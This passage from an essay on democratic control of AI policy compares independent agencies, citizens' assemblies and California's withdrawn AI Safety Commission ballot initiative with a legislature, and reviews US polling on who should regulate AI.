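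Christiano himself considers the model incomplete. Citizens have little control if they choose an aim but can't tell whether anyone is pursuing it, so they also need reasonable confidence that the state is doing what they asked. That confidence depends on information, which reaches affluent and educated people more than others.

Whatever limit Californians had chosen, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's voluntary disclosure to learn of the July 2026 break-in. A legislature that hands the technical work to experts should therefore keep incident-reporting duties broad.

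### Independent agencies

Majone's own argument for delegation is that an agency that doesn't face elections can make more credible promises than politicians can. Elected politicians hold power for a few years and can't bind their successors, so they tend to neglect long-term problems, and nobody can rely on their promises. His main example is public utilities. Once a company has built a waterworks, politicians are tempted to win votes by forcing its prices below cost, and investors who foresee this won't build. Some historians think this is why nearly thirty American states took utility regulation away from their cities between 1907 and 1922.

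AI policy has the same weakness, as Trump's revocation of Biden's order showed. The temptation would be greater with a red line. A legislature might ban a dangerous capability in a quiet year, then come under heavy pressure to make an exception when a model with that capability could also bring new medicines and thousands of jobs. An independent agency would be better placed to keep the ban in place.

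However, Majone's argument supports letting an independent agency apply a limit, but it gives the agency no special claim to choose one. He stresses that legislators can transfer their powers to an agency but "cannot transfer their own legitimacy". The agency has to earn acceptance through a statute that defines its objectives, published reasons for its decisions, public hearings and review by the courts. Even then, the arrangement may not last. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, 2022) describes how elected officials have challenged the legitimacy of independent bodies and sometimes tried to take their powers back.

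None of the compute laws relies on an agency of this kind. New York's new office belongs to a department whose head the governor appoints, and the FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. The European Commission is independent in law, but Majone notes that many commissioners expect to return to politics at home, which makes it hard for them to resist their governments.

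### Citizens' assemblies

Landemore would go much further than advisory panels. Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* summarises her argument that elections produce politicians who resemble one another, share the same blind spots and respond too much to the rich and educated. A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot, as a court chooses jurors, and gives them weeks or months to study an issue. Members have no campaign to fund, which should be an advantage given the AI industry's use of super PACs in 2026.

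Landemore and colleagues cite almost 600 such bodies over two decades, including the Irish assemblies that preceded referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. The French convention on climate made 149 recommendations, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to carry out 146 of them, but the law that parliament passed in 2021 weakened many, according to Washington Monthly. Landemore would prefer some assemblies to make law themselves. An article for Democracy Without Borders also credits her and the philosopher John Tasioulas with a proposal to add randomly chosen citizens to OpenAI's board or replace its appointed members with them.

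The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide would make a political system less democratic. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she considers two reasons for doing so. If an assembly should decide because it reaches better conclusions, a panel of experts might do better still, and it becomes unclear why ordinary people should vote on anything. If it should decide because its members resemble the public, the trouble is that deliberation is meant to change their minds, and afterwards they know things and hold opinions that the public doesn't.

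If 150 Californians studied AI for three months and their conclusion that the state should ban models that design their own successors became law, other Californians would have to obey a rule they had neither considered nor accepted, and they couldn't vote out the people who made it. Lafont argues that a democratic law must be one that the people bound by it can endorse as their own, so the rest of the public would have to be persuaded.

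That standard is demanding, and SB 53 doesn't meet it either, since most Californians have never considered the law. But they can at least vote out the legislators who passed it. Lafont also accepts assemblies as a way to start a debate. If a representative group changes its mind after hearing the evidence, people who already held the group's new view can use the result to challenge the majority. California could convene an assembly on how much AI risk is tolerable and require the legislature to respond publicly to its conclusions. That would supply some of the open debate these laws lacked while leaving the decision with legislators voters can remove.

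A forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, suggests a similar role for assemblies. An assembly is well suited to judging how much risk society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. It is too slow to diagnose a technical failure or manage an emergency, but it could set limits on emergency action in advance. Nobody could have convened an assembly of 150 people during the four days of the July 2026 break-in, but one held earlier could have advised on when officials may shut a model down.

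### Initiative 25-0034A1

Californians can also bypass the legislature by collecting signatures to put a proposed law to a vote. In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat-chartering business, filed an initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. He told Politico he wrote it without lawyers and used chatbots for help with the legal details, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026).

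The amended text of January 2026, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), started from the same number as the state laws. Until the commission wrote its own definition, a system would have counted as frontier AI if it met any one of three tests:

- it took more than 10^26 operations to train;
- it could pass the licensing exams of at least three professions, from a list of five that included law and medicine;
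- it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

The commission would have had to replace this within 150 days of starting work and review its definition at least once a year. In an emergency, a revision could have taken effect on the day of publication, which is much faster than any procedure in current law.

Elected officials would have appointed the seven commissioners, who all needed relevant expertise, to six-year terms. Commissioners could have lost their seats only for causes such as neglect or "bias favoring regulated entities". Legislators could have strengthened the law by a two-thirds vote, but weakening it would have required the voters' approval. As a commitment device, the law would have gone well beyond what Majone describes.

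Under the initiative, though, voters would have handed both the aims and the means to the commission's seven appointed experts in a single vote, and the decision would have been hard to reverse. The text listed five kinds of harm, from job losses to concentrations of power, and left the commission to decide how much of each was too much. The commission also had to define "catastrophic harm", including the number of deaths, for which the interim figure was 10. California's legislators had at least settled that question themselves in SB 53.

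The commission's ordinary powers were weaker than this suggests. It could have delayed a company's new capability for up to 180 days, but only if the company lacked certification and a certified competitor had already shown that better protection was feasible. It could not have used these powers to delay the whole industry. If every developer had neglected the same danger, the commission would have had to wait until it could justify an emergency order, which would have lasted 14 days, or up to 60 if extended after a hearing.

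The initiative also made the territorial problem worse. It defined catastrophe as harm to California and let companies comply through safeguards that applied only to Californian users, so a developer could have given everyone else a version of the model without them.

Voters never had to weigh any of this, because Oldham withdrew the initiative on 26 February (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*). The state had cleared it for circulation earlier that month, and he needed 546,651 signatures by 3 August, according to the California Secretary of State. Campaigns in 2024 spent an average of $15.08 per required signature (Ballotpedia, 2025), and at that rate his signature drive would have cost about $8.2 million. SFist attributes the withdrawal to pressure from OpenAI, which had filed a complaint with the state's campaign watchdog. Oldham had a personal connection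 to an Anthropic employee, which he called "pure coincidence".

His experience was fairly typical. By Klaus and colleagues' count, Californians have submitted 2,152 initiatives since 1911. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, or about one in fifteen of those submitted. The successful ones often have rich backers. Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on a measure that exempted them from a labour law, according to CalMatters (2026).

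AI companies can use ballot initiatives too. After the nonprofit Common Sense Media proposed an initiative on children and chatbots, OpenAI filed a milder rival that largely repeated existing law. The two merged their proposals in January 2026, and OpenAI abandoned the plan a month later. In a joint statement with Encode AI, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) welcomed the withdrawal and objected to "industry writing its own rules". State senator Steve Padilla, who had written the existing law, told CalMatters that legislators should handle the matter because they could hold hearings, and because the merged measure would have amended the state constitution and so been hard to revise.

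### How the alternatives compare

The table judges each body by the four premises, plus its command of technical detail.

| | Equal say | Public reasoning | Removal | Power to bind | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | One vote each, within its territory | Open in principle, often closed in practice | At elections | Yes | Low without outside help |
| Independent agency | Indirect, through those who appoint it | Published reasons that courts can review | Only for cause | Yes, within its statute | High |
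| Citizens' assembly | An equal chance of selection | Strong among members, weak outside | None | Usually none | Moderate after briefing |
| Ballot initiative | One vote each, within the state | Mostly campaign advertising | None, though voters can repeal the law | Yes | Depends on who drafts it |

An agency handles detail better than a legislature and is often better at giving reasons for its decisions, while a citizens' assembly is better at careful discussion among ordinary people. But an agency gets its authority from a statute, and an assembly needs another body to enact its recommendations, so both work better as additions to a legislature than as replacements. The ballot initiative is the only real substitute, and it may be most useful as a threat when legislators refuse to act.

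### Whom the public wants to decide

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but they are divided over who should provide it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little. Asked to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% wanted the federal government to lead.

A Fox News poll is closer to this result than it looks, because it divided the federal vote between two answers. Voters split almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% for the president. Together, Congress and the president had 35%, well ahead of the states.

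The support for industry is harder to interpret. In a later Fox News poll, which Balara (2026) reported in May, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states. Some respondents may trust companies to set their own limits, while others may have meant nearly the opposite, that companies should answer for the harm they cause.

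People are clearer about who should do the testing. A 2025 Gallup survey, cited in the campaign group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, and 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in battleground areas strongly favoured a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 adults what kinds of organisation they would trust to oversee powerful AI, and also found very strong support for oversight.

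Having the government set rules and independent experts run tests would fit Christiano's division of labour fairly well. But someone who wants experts to run the tests may still want elected politicians to decide what counts as a pass.
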